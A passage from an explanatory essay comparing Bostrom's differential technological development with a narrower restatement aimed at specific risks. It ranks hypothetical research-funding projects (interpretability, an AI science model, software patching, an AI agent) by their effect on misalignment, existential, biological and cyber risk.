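In this example, the science model reduces the risk of misalignment by drawing some users away from agents. It increases the risk of misuse because it might help skilled people design a dangerous pathogen, which is Sandbrink's worry about biological design tools. It also helps against other dangers by speeding up research, though it helps less than the agent does.

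If the funder applies the restatement to misalignment, the first column ranks interpretability first, followed by the science model, patching and the agent. The existential-risk version gives the same order when the background risk is low. In either case, the funder should choose interpretability and avoid the agent.

When the background risk is high, the science model ranks first under the existential-risk version, followed by interpretability, the agent and then patching. The agent now reduces total risk, though it is not the best use of the grant, and a funder looking only at misalignment would still reject it. Companies already spend so much on agents that one more grant would probably change little, which is another reason for a public funder following either version to choose something else.

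The science model's lead is less secure than it looks in the table, because nobody has built a finished model of this kind. If the project had only a 50 per cent chance of success, and failure had no effect, its expected effect at the higher background risk would be −13, which is worse than interpretability's −20.

The ranking also changes if the funder applies the restatement to another risk. A funder worried about biological misuse would rank the science model near the bottom, however well it reduced misalignment. One worried about cyberattacks would probably choose patching, if owners could install the patches quickly enough.

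The two versions differ most reliably on patching. If the tool would prevent fifty hospital shutdowns a year, a funder who named cyberattacks as the risk would consider that an excellent result, without needing to estimate the chance that civilisation ends. Those shutdowns do not appear in the table above, where patching never ranks higher than third under the existential-risk version.

### New vocabulary or a narrower aim?

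The restatement arguably mostly puts Bostrom's advice into language that a research agency can use. The way people presented it gives this view some support. In their forum post, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues said that they had adapted his concept. Science|Business' *Inside effective altruism's plan to stop science killing us all* connected the proposal with technology assessment, an older practice of examining the effects of innovations. But the article also treated the proposal as a plan against catastrophe from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others.

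For misaligned AI, the two versions give largely the same advice. Both favour a year's delay when the background risk is low, and both rank the four projects in the same order, so a funder who already works on AI safety might switch versions without noticing a difference. They differ on the hospital shutdowns, because a public agency that adopted the restatement could put most of its money into preventing ordinary harms that Bostrom's version would hardly count. Many governments would consider that an improvement, since preventing such harms is a large part of their job.

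Another objection is that narrowing the aim to a specific risk loses what mattered most in the original. Bostrom wanted people to compare dangers, including the danger of not having a powerful technology when they need it. The 2 per cent example supports this objection, because someone who looked only at AI would choose the delay even though it makes an existential catastrophe more likely. The health and AI safety departments could likewise work against each other for years, even if each judged its own risk correctly.

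But to add up the dangers, a policymaker has to estimate the background risk. In the delay example, the advice reverses when that risk is about 1.1 per cent a year, and nobody can measure existential risk precisely enough to be sure whether it is above or below that figure. To apply the restatement, the policymaker only has to judge whether a delay would make AI safer, which is still difficult but easier than estimating the background risk. However, leaving out the other dangers can lead to the wrong decision when they are large.

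A government could recover much of what the restatement omits by naming several risks and comparing them before it acts. Requiring this would be sensible for any decision that could delay superintelligence for years, because such a delay might affect other dangers as much as it affects AI risk. A funder deciding whether to pay for software patches can safely skip the comparison.
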